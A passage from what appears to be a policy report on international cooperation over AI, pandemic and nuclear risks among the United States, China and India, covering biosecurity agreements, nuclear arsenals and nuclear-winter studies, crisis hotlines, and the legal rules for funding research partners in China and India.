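The concentration of computing power is another reason to prefer a small group of countries. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. A rule on training adopted by only these two countries would cover about nine-tenths of that computing power.

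But other countries would have to take the small group's word for it, because most of them lack the expertise to assess a frontier model. Indian officials have already objected to being left out of consultations that lead to regulation. The objection is partly about national pride, but it also has a practical basis, since a US–Chinese rule on open-weight models would do little if Indian companies kept hosting the models without safeguards.

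China says it speaks for countries in this position. According to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi presented the new organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South and warned that unequal access to AI could create "new historical injustices". China does offer these countries training and free models. But the organisation has only 38 members, a fifth of the UN's 193, and India, the most populous developing country, isn't one of them. BRICS leaders, with India in the chair, claimed a similar role for BRICS in the *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026). China has also negotiated its incident channel with the United States alone, so it clearly finds small groups useful when it belongs to them.

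Each agreement should include the countries that have to act on it. Limits on training require action by the United States and China. Safeguards on open-weight models must also involve India and any other country with large hosting companies, and incident reporting must involve almost every country. The opinion piece published by GCSP argues for narrow instruments of this kind, including a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, and notes that civil aviation and nuclear safety also began with practical steps. It draws on work by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, which may help the idea gain support from the Indian government.

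The incident-report format could go through both tracks. After American and Chinese research groups drafted it, an Indian group would check whether a company that only hosts models could fill it in, and present the result at the Dialogue in New York in May. Every country could comment on the blank form, but completed reports would go only to the governments that need them.

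## Working together on pandemics and nuclear war

Scientists and governments have cooperated to prevent pandemics and nuclear war for much longer than they have to prevent AI accidents, so there is more evidence about which kinds of cooperation last. Both dangers concern China and India directly. A new virus can spread from any large city to the rest of the world within weeks, and India has border disputes with two other nuclear powers, China and Pakistan.

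### Ways to prevent a pandemic

The International Health Regulations, which bind China and India, require a government to tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about an outbreak within 24 hours of judging that it might become an international emergency. A government can therefore delay the report by delaying the judgement. If cases double every week, a three-week delay means eight times as many infections.

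Laboratories and vaccine factories also have accidents. In 2019 a factory in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant and released bacteria through its exhaust, and more than 10,000 people caught brucellosis. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. Each country could learn from the other's accident reports without exchanging pathogens.

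Another precaution is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which companies make from a sequence that the customer sends them. The company compares the sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and checks that the customer has a good reason to want it. A customer who is turned away can try a company with weaker checks, so screening works best if every country does it. Screening software also has to improve as AI does. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that the software missed many of them.

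Governments can also limit experiments that make a pathogen deadlier or more contagious. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 sorts biotechnology research by risk and bars individuals from doing the riskier kinds, which only organisations may do. India relies on a biosafety committee in each institution and a national committee that reviews genetic engineering.

Neither country seems to have a law that specifically requires DNA companies to screen orders. Some large producers with factories in China, such as GenScript, belong to an industry group whose members promise to screen them anyway. Andrew Yao and other Chinese cryptographers have worked with American colleagues on SecureDNA, which they described in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024). SecureDNA screens encrypted orders, so a company in Shenzhen could use it without showing Americans what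 its customers are buying.

### The Tianjin Guidelines and the weapons convention

The clearest Chinese-American success in biosecurity is a code of conduct for biologists. In 2016 China and Pakistan proposed a model code written by scholars at Tianjin University, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP endorses Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines*. From January 2021 the university worked with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, to turn the code into ten general principles. The US State Department and China's foreign ministry both supported the work, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2021).

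The drafters finished in July 2021, after taking comments from scientists in more than 20 countries. The principles cover topics such as training, managing risks throughout a project, and deciding carefully what to publish. An institute could apply them by having a second scientist review each risky experiment before it starts.

China proposed the original text of the guidelines and the Americans helped rewrite it, so both could take credit. *Letter dated 23 September 2021 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2021), from China's mission to the United Nations, presented the guidelines as joint work by Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins University. The South China Morning Post described them as the product of an effort led by China and Pakistan.

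The guidelines are voluntary, and nobody checks whether laboratories follow them. The InterAcademy Partnership wanted the members of the Biological Weapons Convention to endorse them, but the convention's 2022 review conference ended without an endorsement.

China, India and the United States all belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has banned these weapons since 1975 but provides no inspectors. The United States rejected a draft inspection protocol in 2001. A working group has discussed compliance, scientific advice and aid since 2023, but it had not agreed on a package of measures by the end of 2025.

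All three governments say they want some form of verification. China and India favour a binding protocol, while Trump told the United Nations in September 2025 that his administration would develop an AI system to check compliance. Verification would be hard even with political agreement, because a vaccine factory needs much of the same equipment as a bioweapons factory.

### The American dialogue with India

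The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency has funded the main biosecurity dialogue between the United States and India. The UPMC Center for Health Security, which later moved to Johns Hopkins, originally proposed only two meetings, but there had been nine by May 2023. The first took place in Washington in September 2016, according to the center's *US-India Strategic Dialogue on Biosecurity* (2016).

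*India–United States Track 1.5 Strategic Biosecurity Dialogue* (Nagar and Gronvall, 2023) describes the dialogue's ninth session, whose Indian host was the Regional Centre for Biotechnology, part of the science ministry. The Indian delegation included the head of India's disease surveillance programme, a retired ambassador and an executive from the vaccine company Biological E. Several delegates could act on a good idea without waiting for a minister's approval.

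The participants also met National Security Council staff at the White House, a month before Prime Minister Modi's state visit. They proposed joint searches for new pathogens, shared environmental surveillance, training for laboratory workers, and work on producing prototype vaccines within 30 days. The officials said a new US-India technology initiative might later include biosecurity, but it had no concrete projects on the subject at the time.

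The dialogue has produced detailed public reports and given Indian specialists access to senior American officials, but it is harder to find a programme that it led to. Nagar and Gronvall expected a tenth session in India in 2024, but there seems to be no public report of one. A funder could have added a lot for little money by paying someone to follow up two of the ninth session's proposals with the responsible agencies.

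Pentagon funding also creates political problems. China and Russia have accused the same Pentagon agency of supporting secret weapons work in Ukraine, without offering good evidence. In 2020 *The Hindu* reported that India had ordered an inquiry into a study of bats and bat hunters in Nagaland, which the agency had funded and to which researchers from the Wuhan Institute of Virology had contributed. Indian scientists may reasonably prefer a civilian sponsor.

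One alternative is a partnership within Asia. In July 2025, India's Centre for National Security Studies and a health security centre at the National University of Singapore ran an exercise in Bengaluru on biological threats from states and other groups (Centre for National Security Studies, 2026). A Singaporean partner might find it easier to invite Chinese scientists later.

### How the COVID-19 dispute damaged cooperation

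After COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, foreign scientists wanted to know how the virus had first infected people. China gave them some information but withheld much of what they needed.

| What outsiders wanted | What they received |
|---|---|
| The virus's genome, January 2020 | Zhang Yongzhen's team in Shanghai published it on 11 January through an Australian colleague. The authorities closed his laboratory for "rectification" the next day. |
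| Raw data on 174 early patients, requested by a WHO team in early 2021 | Summaries and analysis |
| Audits of laboratories in Wuhan, proposed by the WHO in July 2021 | A refusal |
| Hundreds of early virus sequences, details of animals sold at markets, and laboratory safety records | Nothing by June 2025, according to the WHO's advisory group |

Chinese officials cited patient privacy and said the United States was using the investigation to blame China. Neither reason justifies withholding a list of market animals, although privacy is a fair reason to remove names from medical records, and American politicians had looked for someone to blame.

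As a result, nobody can settle where the virus came from. The WHO's advisory group thought the available evidence favoured an animal origin but could not rule out a laboratory accident. In January 2025 the CIA said, with low confidence, that a laboratory origin was more likely. If the virus came from animals, China's secrecy has deprived its own scientists of the best way to clear themselves.

The dispute damaged later cooperation. In 2023 the US government barred the Wuhan institute from federal funding for ten years. In May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous pathogen research in China, and in January 2026 the United States left the WHO. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because Trump had already tried to leave the WHO in 2020 and the United States and China were already quarrelling over trade and technology.

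Yet Tianjin University and Johns Hopkins finished their guidelines in the same month that the Chinese government refused the laboratory audits. They could probably agree because the guidelines concerned future conduct and didn't require anyone to admit a past mistake.

Close working relationships before the outbreak might also have helped. After SARS in 2003, American and Chinese disease agencies worked together for years. When the H7N9 strain of bird flu infected people in 2013, Chinese scientists shared its genetic sequences on the day they announced the first cases. But Reuters reported in March 2020 that the CDC had cut its staff in China from about 47 to 14 over two years, and an American adviser who worked inside China's disease agency had left in July 2019. Even a full staff might have learned little, since officials in Wuhan were also slow to share information with Beijing.

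India has had a smaller dispute over pandemic data. The WHO estimated that the country had 4.7 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, about ten times its official COVID-19 count, and the Indian government rejected the WHO's method. A joint project with either country should therefore settle in advance who can see the original records if the partners disagree about a result.

### The arsenals of China, India and Pakistan

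*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that the United States and Russia each had more than 5,000 warheads in January 2026, including retired ones.

| Country | Warheads, January 2025 | Warheads, January 2026 | Possibly deployed on missiles or at bases | Policy on first use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
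| China | 600 | 620 | 34 | Promises never to use nuclear weapons first |
| India | 180 | 190 | 12 | Promises the same, but reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | None | Keeps the option |

Projections of China's arsenal vary. Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted* cites a projection of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that number, China would have to add roughly 75 to 95 a year, compared with 20 in 2025. The Pentagon also noted slower production in its latest report. But Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that the estimates in such reports have often been too low, and quotes an American commander who said that China had outpaced every previous estimate.

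Tong Zhao, a specialist on Chinese nuclear policy, thinks that Beijing expanded its nuclear arsenal largely because it believed that its apparent weakness was encouraging American assertiveness. The build-up also affects India and Pakistan. India has responded to China with longer-range missiles and nuclear-armed submarines, and Pakistan has to consider that India could use some of these weapons against it. Pakistan has developed short-range nuclear weapons to stop an Indian invasion, and its missile programme has had considerable Chinese help, according to The New Indian Express' *First N-strike was the fear. Misreading is the new one* (2026).

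The link to Pakistan is the weakest part of this explanation. Pakistan's estimated stockpile didn't grow in 2025, and Kristensen and Korda point out that Pakistan still heavily influences India's planning. Pakistan also fears India's larger conventional army and would probably want nuclear weapons even if China had none. Still, India is unlikely to accept a limit on its forces that ignores China, and China will likewise object to a limit that ignores the United States.

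Outsiders can't verify a promise never to use nuclear weapons first, but it is easier to believe when a country stores its warheads separately from its missiles, as China and India traditionally have. Both may now be deploying a few warheads on missiles. China is also building a warning system that can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert commanders within three to four minutes. If China adopted a launch-on-warning policy, a false alarm could lead it to fire first, believing it was retaliating.

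India's promise is uncertain too. In 2019 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said that future policy would depend on circumstances. China reaffirmed its own promise in November 2025. In 2024 it proposed a treaty against first use among the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. The proposal leaves out India, the only other country with a similar policy.

Beijing has avoided nuclear talks with Delhi because it doesn't want to recognise India as a nuclear power. Retired officers and scientists could still discuss practical steps, such as advance notice of missile tests. India has had such an agreement with Pakistan since 2005 but doesn't seem to have one with China. The Chinese participants may not know their government's plans, because Zhao says many senior officials and experts don't.

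### The global effects of a war between India and Pakistan

Owen Toon and colleagues modelled a nuclear war between India and Pakistan in *Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India portend regional and global catastrophe* (2019). In their scenario, terrorists attack India's parliament in 2025 and the fighting escalates until India uses 100 nuclear weapons against cities and Pakistan uses 150.

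The explosions kill 50 million to 125 million people, depending on the size of the weapons. Burning cities send 16 million to 36 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight warms the soot, and it rises higher, where rain can't wash it out. The Earth's surface then receives 20 to 35 per cent less sunlight and cools by 2 to 5°C. Rainfall drops by 15 to 30 per cent, and plant growth on land falls by a similar proportion. Recovery takes more than ten years.

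In a 2022 paper in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that even 5 million tonnes of soot from a nuclear war would reduce the calories from the world's main crops by about 7 per cent over the following years. In their larger scenarios for a war between India and Pakistan, more than two billion people could die of hunger, most of them in other countries. These estimates assume that countries stop trading food and adapt only partly, so a well-organised response could save many people.

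Scientists disagree mainly about how much soot would rise high enough. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, simulated the fire from one bomb in detail and concluded that most of the soot would stay low and soon wash out. Alan Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that Reisner's team had chosen a suburban area with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too early. A team at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found in 2020 that the result depended strongly on how much fuel the city contained.

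Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 supports part of Toon's argument. It rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres over two months as the sun heated it. This shows that sunlight can lift soot that is already high enough, but not how much soot would reach that height from Karachi or Delhi, where concrete buildings may burn poorly. Indian and Pakistani engineers could improve the estimates by measuring how much combustible material typical neighbourhoods contain. They should publish averages rather than maps, so that nobody can use the results to choose targets.

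The scenario is also severe because Pakistan would have to fire almost nine-tenths of its present arsenal at cities, and India more than half. A smaller war is more likely, but even a small fraction of Toon's estimated death toll would make it one of the worst disasters in history.

### Emergency lines in May 2025

The 2025 crisis between India and Pakistan began when gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement, and attacked targets there on 7 May. Over four days, India struck air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda think have nuclear missions. Both governments deliberately kept the fighting conventional, but the crisis increased concern about sudden escalation.

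The Indian and Pakistani armies have a direct telephone line between their directors-general of military operations. India's director-general, Rajiv Ghai, said he tried to explain the first strikes to his Pakistani counterpart, who rebuffed him and warned of a severe response. On 10 May they spoke at 3.35 p.m. Indian time and agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. They spoke again on 12 May, after each side accused the other of violating the agreement.

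It is hard to say how much the line contributed. American officials had been telephoning both governments, and Trump announced the ceasefire himself. Pakistan thanked him, while India insisted that the two armies had settled it directly. At the least, the line let two officers who commanded forces agree on an exact time without first working out whom to call.

A hotline can also fail because nobody uses it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile, without a warhead, into Pakistan. India admitted it publicly two days later, and Pakistan complained that India should have used the military hotline at once. The rules for the US-China channel on AI incidents should therefore require the duty officer to call. The Lima agreement on human control over nuclear weapons doesn't cover this problem.

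### The laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

From the mid-1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists worked together on arms control and the protection of nuclear material. The American side included the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, and the main Chinese participant was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's warheads. In 1998 they demonstrated a system for guarding and counting nuclear material at an institute in Beijing. Both countries benefited, because stolen uranium would be dangerous whichever country it came from.

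The exchanges ended soon afterwards. In May 1999 a US House committee chaired by Christopher Cox published a report accusing China of stealing the designs of America's most advanced warheads. Congress restricted foreign visits to the laboratories. China suspended official talks on arms control in response to the American bombing of its embassy in Belgrade that May.

Much of the Cox Report was disputed. Specialists at Stanford University, including a former director of Livermore, published a long critique that found errors and unsupported conclusions. The best-known accusation concerned the W88 warhead. The Chinese document that had prompted suspicion was dated 1988, years before the joint programme began, so its information about the warhead couldn't have come from the exchanges.

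Even so, critics of the exchanges reasonably worried that weapons designers who met regularly could let secrets slip, and that a visitor could learn something from the questions a colleague avoided. The programme's defenders had too little public evidence that its benefits were worth this risk, and members of Congress had little to lose by ending it.

Cooperation later resumed on the least sensitive part of the work. The two countries held another demonstration on protecting nuclear material in 2005, and in 2016 they opened a nuclear security training centre in Beijing, for which the United States had supplied equipment. The weapons laboratories did not resume exchanges on the earlier scale.

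### Designing projects that can survive a quarrel

A project has a better chance of surviving if it does one limited job that both sides would miss. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack those facilities. They did so again in January 2026, less than eight months after their 2025 war. Each government gives up little and receives the same kind of list in return. The yearly exchange didn't prevent the war, but neither country wants to be blamed for ending the exchange.

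A funder could apply the same idea to synthetic DNA. An institute in Singapore might send companies in China, India and the United States 200 test orders each per year, half of them for sequences that resemble dangerous ones. Suppose a company stops 88 of those 100 suspicious orders and wrongly stops six of the harmless ones. The institute would privately tell the company which 12 it missed, and publish only the average for all the companies. Every company would learn how to improve its screening, and no government would see another country's customer orders.

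The institute could also help the three countries agree on what each would share in the first week of an outbreak. The list might include the genome, the dates and places of the first known cases, samples from nearby animals, and an inventory of the pathogens in local laboratories. Health officials should practise using the agreement every year on an invented outbreak, in a different country each time. Once people have started dying, any request for laboratory records will sound like an accusation, so the countries need to agree beforehand that all three will hand them over.

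Congress or an Indian minister may still end a project for reasons unrelated to its quality. The organisers should therefore keep a public account of what each side has received and what it has not been allowed to see, and brief sceptical politicians before any scandal. The scientists in the laboratory exchanges would have been easier to defend in 1999 if members of Congress had already known exactly what the scientists discussed.

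## Funding and staffing the work within the law

A foreign foundation usually has to go through the Chinese police or the Indian home ministry before it can pay for a project in either country. An American foundation must also follow US rules on technology, sanctions and visas. These rules change often, so a funder should ask a lawyer in each country to check them before it signs anything.

### Paying a partner in China

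China's Overseas NGO law covers foreign foundations, associations and think tanks, including those from Hong Kong. The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, led the drafting. NPC Observer's *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Managing the Activities* lists no amendment since November 2017. A foundation may not work on the mainland, or pay anyone there to work on its behalf, unless it registers an office or a Chinese partner files the work as a temporary activity. Many foreign groups still struggle with both procedures, according to Morgan Lewis' *Navigating the Evolving Foreign NGO Regulatory Landscape in China* (2026).

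An office suits a funder that plans to stay for years.

1. The foundation shows that it has done real work outside the mainland for at least two years.
2. It finds a Chinese sponsoring body, usually a ministry or provincial department, that will supervise its work. No department has to agree, so many applications end here.
3. It applies to the provincial police within 30 days of getting the sponsor's consent. The police have 60 days to decide.
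4. It sends the sponsor and the police a plan and a report every year. The police may visit the office, question staff, copy documents and check bank accounts.

A temporary activity suits a single grant.

1. The foundation signs an agreement with a state body, a public institution such as a university, or a registered social organisation. Companies don't qualify, so a foundation couldn't use this route to pay Z.ai to test a model.
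2. The Chinese partner gets any approvals it needs from its own superiors. It then files the agreement, the budget and proof of where the money came from with the police, at least 15 days before work starts.
3. The foundation pays into the partner's bank account, and the partner keeps separate accounts for the project.
4. The activity can last up to a year, after which the partner must file again. It reports to the police within 30 days of finishing.

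If nobody files the required paperwork, the police can confiscate the money and detain those responsible for up to ten days. The risk of detention is much greater for the Chinese partner than for a programme officer in San Francisco.

The law lets foreign universities and scientific institutes follow the ordinary rules for academic exchange when they work with Chinese counterparts on science or engineering. A foundation could therefore pay for a British university's half of a joint study while the Chinese university paid for its own. This arrangement should work for a study that tests AI models, but a study of AI policy might not count as science or engineering.

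ICNL, a legal organisation that tracks laws on civil society, also reports broad informal bans on work in fields such as advocacy, labour and religion. AI testing isn't one of those fields, but a test that asked models about political censorship could easily be seen as advocacy.

### Taking data out of China

Rules that the CAC issued in March 2024 allow data from academic cooperation to leave China without special clearance if it contains no personal information and no "important data", a category that officials define. A table of refusal rates should qualify, but transcripts of real users' chatbot conversations might not. Exporting sensitive personal information requires a standard contract or a certificate, even if it concerns only one person.

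Since 2021, China has barred people in the country from sharing unpublished security flaws with foreigners other than the product's maker. In a joint project to repair open-source software, a Chinese engineer could therefore warn the software's maintainers but not the American team.

China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect in January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China*. It applies to any foreigner who endangers China's network security, and the police can freeze assets in severe cases, according to Linklaters' *China’s 2025 Cybersecurity Law Amendments*. Foreign testers should therefore download a Chinese model and attack it on their own computers, and never attack the company's live service without written permission.

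### Paying a partner in India

The FCRA covers donations from almost any foreign source, even if they pass through an intermediary. The procedure below is based on the text in India Code's *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act, 2010* (2010), current to July 2026, and new rules from June 2026.

1. **Choose a route.** Registration lasts five years and is open to bodies that have operated for at least three. Prior permission covers one project and one donor. The home ministry "ordinarily" decides within 90 days, but it can take longer.
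2. **Choose a purpose.** Under the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026* (2026), a body that registers must pick its purposes from a list and name the states where it will work. AI testing fits best under "research institutions, think-tanks, innovation labs, and academic chairs". Bodies that had already registered have until June 2027 to say which purposes and states they want to keep.
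3. **Check the board.** The ministry will ordinarily turn down a body whose trustees or managers include foreigners who aren't of Indian origin. A foreign funder shouldn't ask for a seat on the board.
4. **Open the bank account.** All foreign donations must first arrive at the State Bank of India's main branch in New Delhi. The recipient can then move the money to its other accounts.
5. **Spend the money in India.** The recipient may use it only for the approved purpose and may not pass it to another organisation. It can pay a translator's invoice, but it can't give part of the grant to a university. Administration may take no more than 20 per cent of each year's foreign donations unless the ministry approves more.
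6. **Report every year.** The recipient must name the original donor, even if the money came through an intermediary, according to the Press Information Bureau's *FCRA* (2026).

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Proposal regarding processing of prior permission application under FCRA, 2010* (2025) also requires recipients to spend money received with prior permission within four years of approval.

Some public universities may not need any of this, because the government has exempted bodies that it created and wholly owns if the state auditor must audit their accounts. The exemption probably covers the IITs, but a funder should get the institute to confirm this in writing. The exemption doesn't allow a professor there to take the grant personally.

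The ministry may refuse an application in order to protect India's "security, strategic, scientific or economic interest", and sometimes it needn't explain why. It can also suspend a registration for up to 360 days, during which the group can't receive foreign money or spend what it already has without approval. After a cancellation, the group can't apply again for three years. In July 2026 India had 14,449 active registrations, 22,498 cancelled and 15,212 expired, according to *The Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026* (Sriram, 2026). Many of the groups that lost their registration had probably stopped working or filing accounts, so the figures exaggerate the risk to a careful group.

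Even a prominent institution can lose its registration. The ministry suspended the registration of the Centre for Policy Research, one of Delhi's best-known think tanks, in February 2023 and cancelled it in January 2024. The centre said the ministry had treated policy reports on its website as current-affairs programming, which no one may fund with foreign money. The centre lost most of its staff. An Indian group that publishes commentary on AI policy should fund that work with Indian money and use foreign grants for technical research.

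Under a bill before Parliament, if a group failed to renew its registration, the government could take over everything it had bought even partly with foreign money. The group couldn't appeal against a refusal to renew, Sriram notes, and its managers would have to prove that they weren't to blame for its offences. The bill would also cut the maximum prison sentence from five years to one. The lower house sent it to a joint committee in August (Bakshi, 2026, *Lok Sabha Refers FCRA Amendment Bill 2026 To JPC*). The committee may report in the session that will probably open on 21 December (ETV Bharat, 2026, *FCRA బిల్లుపై మోదీ సర్కార్ ఫోకస్*).

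The takeover of assets when a group's registration isn't renewed wouldn't apply to assets bought under prior permission. A group with one foreign grant is therefore safer with prior permission than with registration, and it should rent computing power instead of buying servers.

### American rules on the donor's side

Export rules matter even to a foundation that ships nothing. Under the Export Administration Regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. The rule doesn't apply to US permanent residents.

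These rules don't cover most academic safety research, because they exempt published information and technology that arises from fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics that the team intends to publish and on which it has accepted no proprietary or national-security restrictions. A Chinese co-author can see the methods, drafts and results of such a project. But the exemption doesn't cover controlled information that a company lends to the team, and the team can lose the exemption by letting a sponsor veto publication. A contract can safely give a company 30 days to check a paper for its own secrets, but it shouldn't let the company block an embarrassing result. The exemption also doesn't permit Americans to help foreign weapons programmes or Chinese military intelligence.

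The Treasury's list of blocked persons is easy to confuse with the Commerce Department's Entity List. The Treasury's list forbids almost any dealings, including grants. The Entity List restricts goods, software and technology, but it doesn't ban payments or the exchange of published research. The Commerce Department added Tianjin University to the Entity List in December 2020, and the university still finished its biosecurity guidelines with Johns Hopkins seven months later. In September 2025 the department extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but in November 2025 it suspended this change for a year, so a funder should check whether it applies again.

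Since April 2025 the Justice Department has also restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China. The restrictions cover even small datasets of some kinds, such as the genomes of more than 100 people. Separately, tax law requires private foundations that fund a foreign group either to establish beforehand that it is equivalent to an American public charity or to supervise and report on how the money is spent.

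Visa rules can stop a project that meets every other legal requirement. A 2020 US proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to bodies that support the Chinese military's use of civilian technology. In September 2025, another US proclamation imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B work visas, initially for a year. Indians receive most H-1B visas. Britain vets students from China and some other countries before they can do postgraduate work in AI, as 80,000 Hours notes. China, by contrast, has offered a new visa for foreign scientists and engineers since October 2025.

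Legal work can still attract Congress's attention. In 2018 two Republicans on the House Natural Resources Committee asked the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group with an office in Beijing, whether it should register as a foreign agent. In 2024 a House report criticised American universities' research ties with China, and Georgia Tech and Berkeley withdrew from joint institutes there. A foundation should expect to hand over its emails one day. For each grant, it should keep a two-page note on how the work benefits Americans, what checks the foundation made, and what it refused to share.

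### What the restrictions protect and what they cost

In its factsheet, the Indian government argues that citizens should know who pays to influence their politics, and compares the FCRA with American, British and Australian laws on foreign influence. In 2022, the Supreme Court largely upheld the tighter restrictions of 2020, according to Bhatt & Joshi Associates' *India’s Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Bill, 2026*. China's leaders fear that foreign money could support a movement against the Party. Both governments also have reason to watch AI testing closely, because it can expose weaknesses in their own countries' systems.

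The factsheet's comparison is only partly fair. The foreign laws it cites mostly require people to disclose political work for a foreign principal. An American university must disclose large foreign gifts, but it doesn't need the US government's permission to accept a research grant from India.

Disclosure is a small burden for an honest project, and published accounts help it answer critics. The ban on regranting is a much larger one, because work on catastrophic AI risk in India depends on small, new groups that can't easily get their own permission to receive foreign money. *Far-off funders and effective global philanthropy*, an essay about global development, argues that rich donors should give money to local specialists who would pass it on to groups they know. An Indian organisation could not legally do that with a foreign grant. It could only recommend groups, and each would need its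 own permission.

The new rules also discourage small grants, because a group must spend at least Rs 10 lakh (about $10,500) of foreign money over two years to keep its registration. Sriram (2026), in *Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Amendment Rules, 2026*, questions whether the ministry had the power to impose several of these conditions without Parliament, but a funder shouldn't count on a court striking them down.

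### A $200,000 grant to each country

*The spending rate and planning times in this example are guesses.* Suppose an American foundation offers $200,000 each to an Indian non-profit and a university in Shanghai. Each would spend $12,500 a month for 16 months testing whether open-weight models refuse dangerous requests. The foundation first checks both against the American lists, chooses its tax procedure and guarantees the right to publish. These steps might take six weeks.

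| | Indian non-profit | Chinese university |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Prior permission from the home ministry | Temporary-activity filing with the Shanghai police |
| Official time | "Ordinarily" 90 days | 15 days' notice |
| Time to plan for | 6 to 9 months | 3 to 6 months, mainly for the university's own approvals |
| Likeliest refusal | The ministry sees a risk to security | The university decides not to file |
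| Where the money arrives | State Bank of India, New Delhi | The university's account |
| Administration | At most $40,000 | No cap in the Overseas NGO law; the university sets its charge |
| Regranting | Forbidden | Only if the filing allows for it |
| Later obstacle | Inspection before the next instalment | New filing after 12 months |

The Indian non-profit could run out of foreign money between instalments of its grant. The ministry can release large grants made under prior permission in instalments, and since 2020 it has done so for sums above Rs 1 crore, a little over $100,000. It releases the second instalment only after the recipient has spent 75 per cent of the first and officials have inspected the work. With two instalments of $100,000, the non-profit would have spent $75,000 after six months and have enough left for another two months. If the inspection took four months, it would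 have no foreign money for two months, so it needs about $25,000 from Indian donors to keep paying its staff.

The administrative cap applies to each financial year. If the instalments arrive in different years, the non-profit can spend $20,000 on administration in each. Spending $30,000 on lawyers and accountants in the first year would exceed the cap, even if the two-year total stayed below $40,000. Under the new rules, the pay of anyone who manages the organisation also counts as administration. Paying an engineer who sits on the board could therefore use up much of the allowance, so somebody who isn't a manager should lead the tests.

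In Shanghai, the simplest change is to shorten the project to 12 months, so that the university files only once. Before anyone runs a test, the foundation and the university should also agree on exactly which results may leave China. If the university won't file, the foundation shouldn't try to avoid the filing by paying into another account. It could instead fund a British university to run the same tests and invite the Shanghai team to repeat them with the team's own money.

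### Alternatives to a direct grant

| Alternative | What the funder still needs | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowships abroad | Visas | Skills, if the fellows don't go home |
| A base in Singapore | Chinese or Indian permission for any grant sent onward | Daily contact with companies and officials |
| A base in Hong Kong | A mainland filing, and American export checks that treat Hong Kong as part of China | Distance from Beijing's security laws |
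| Local donors | A donor who cares about severe risks | Control over the subject |
| A contract with a company | Export checks and a real service at a normal price | Independence, and often the right to publish |

Singapore is the best of these places for three-sided projects because the money can stay in the country where the teams meet. A fellowship avoids the FCRA's registration rules, but Indian government employees need the home ministry's permission before a foreign host pays for their travel or hotel. This would apply to staff of NeGD or CERT-In on an exchange.

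Local money is the best long-term source of funding in India. Large Indian companies must spend 2 per cent of their average profits on social causes, which can include research at public universities. The Indian subsidiary of a foreign company may count as a foreign source, so Tata is a safer choice than Google. In China, a local technology founder could fund a university more easily than any foreigner could, but would probably avoid subjects that embarrass other Chinese companies.

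Fees for ordinary services aren't donations under the FCRA. A foreign laboratory can therefore hire an Indian testing company without prior permission. Disguising a grant as a fee would put the company's directors at risk, so the laboratory should order a specific product, such as 4,000 checked translations, and pay the market rate.

### Staff and the safety of partners

Few people speak Chinese well, know how to test an AI model and can explain a grant to a lawyer. A funder will hire faster by pairing a Chinese-speaking policy specialist with an engineer than by waiting for one person with all three skills. 80,000 Hours thinks Chinese citizenship matters most for jobs close to the Chinese government and little for work between China and the West, where a mix of nationalities helps. In India, most candidates speak English, so testing experience is the harder requirement to meet.

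The work can limit a person's later career. Long stays in China and close, continuing contact with Chinese nationals could make an American security clearance harder to get, as Helen Toner of Georgetown University has suggested. But time in China isn't always a disadvantage, since the US government's Boren Awards pay for future officials to study in countries that include China. Chinese staff face a similar problem, because studying abroad for more than six months can disqualify them from some police and judicial posts. Employers should explain these risks before the first trip, keep a record of travel and contacts that staff can show to investigators, and let those who want a government career work from London or Singapore.

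Partners can be detained as well as lose their jobs. In March 2023 Chinese police detained five local employees of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies, and held them for two years. A few months later China widened its espionage law to cover documents and data related to national security, even if they aren't state secrets. A foreign funder that asks a Chinese researcher to find out privately how a company tests its models could put that person at risk of detention too. The funder should limit such requests to published material or send them openly to the company.

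The American government has harmed researchers too. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, alleging that he had concealed links with China. They dropped the case a year later. American scientists with federal grants should therefore disclose every Chinese appointment and payment, however small.

China also punishes institutions abroad. In March 2021 it sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a leading European think tank. A funder that relies on a single institute for its China expertise could suddenly lose its access.

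### When to pause or stop

A funder should stop and ask questions if a partner:

- says that a filing is unnecessary because nobody checks;
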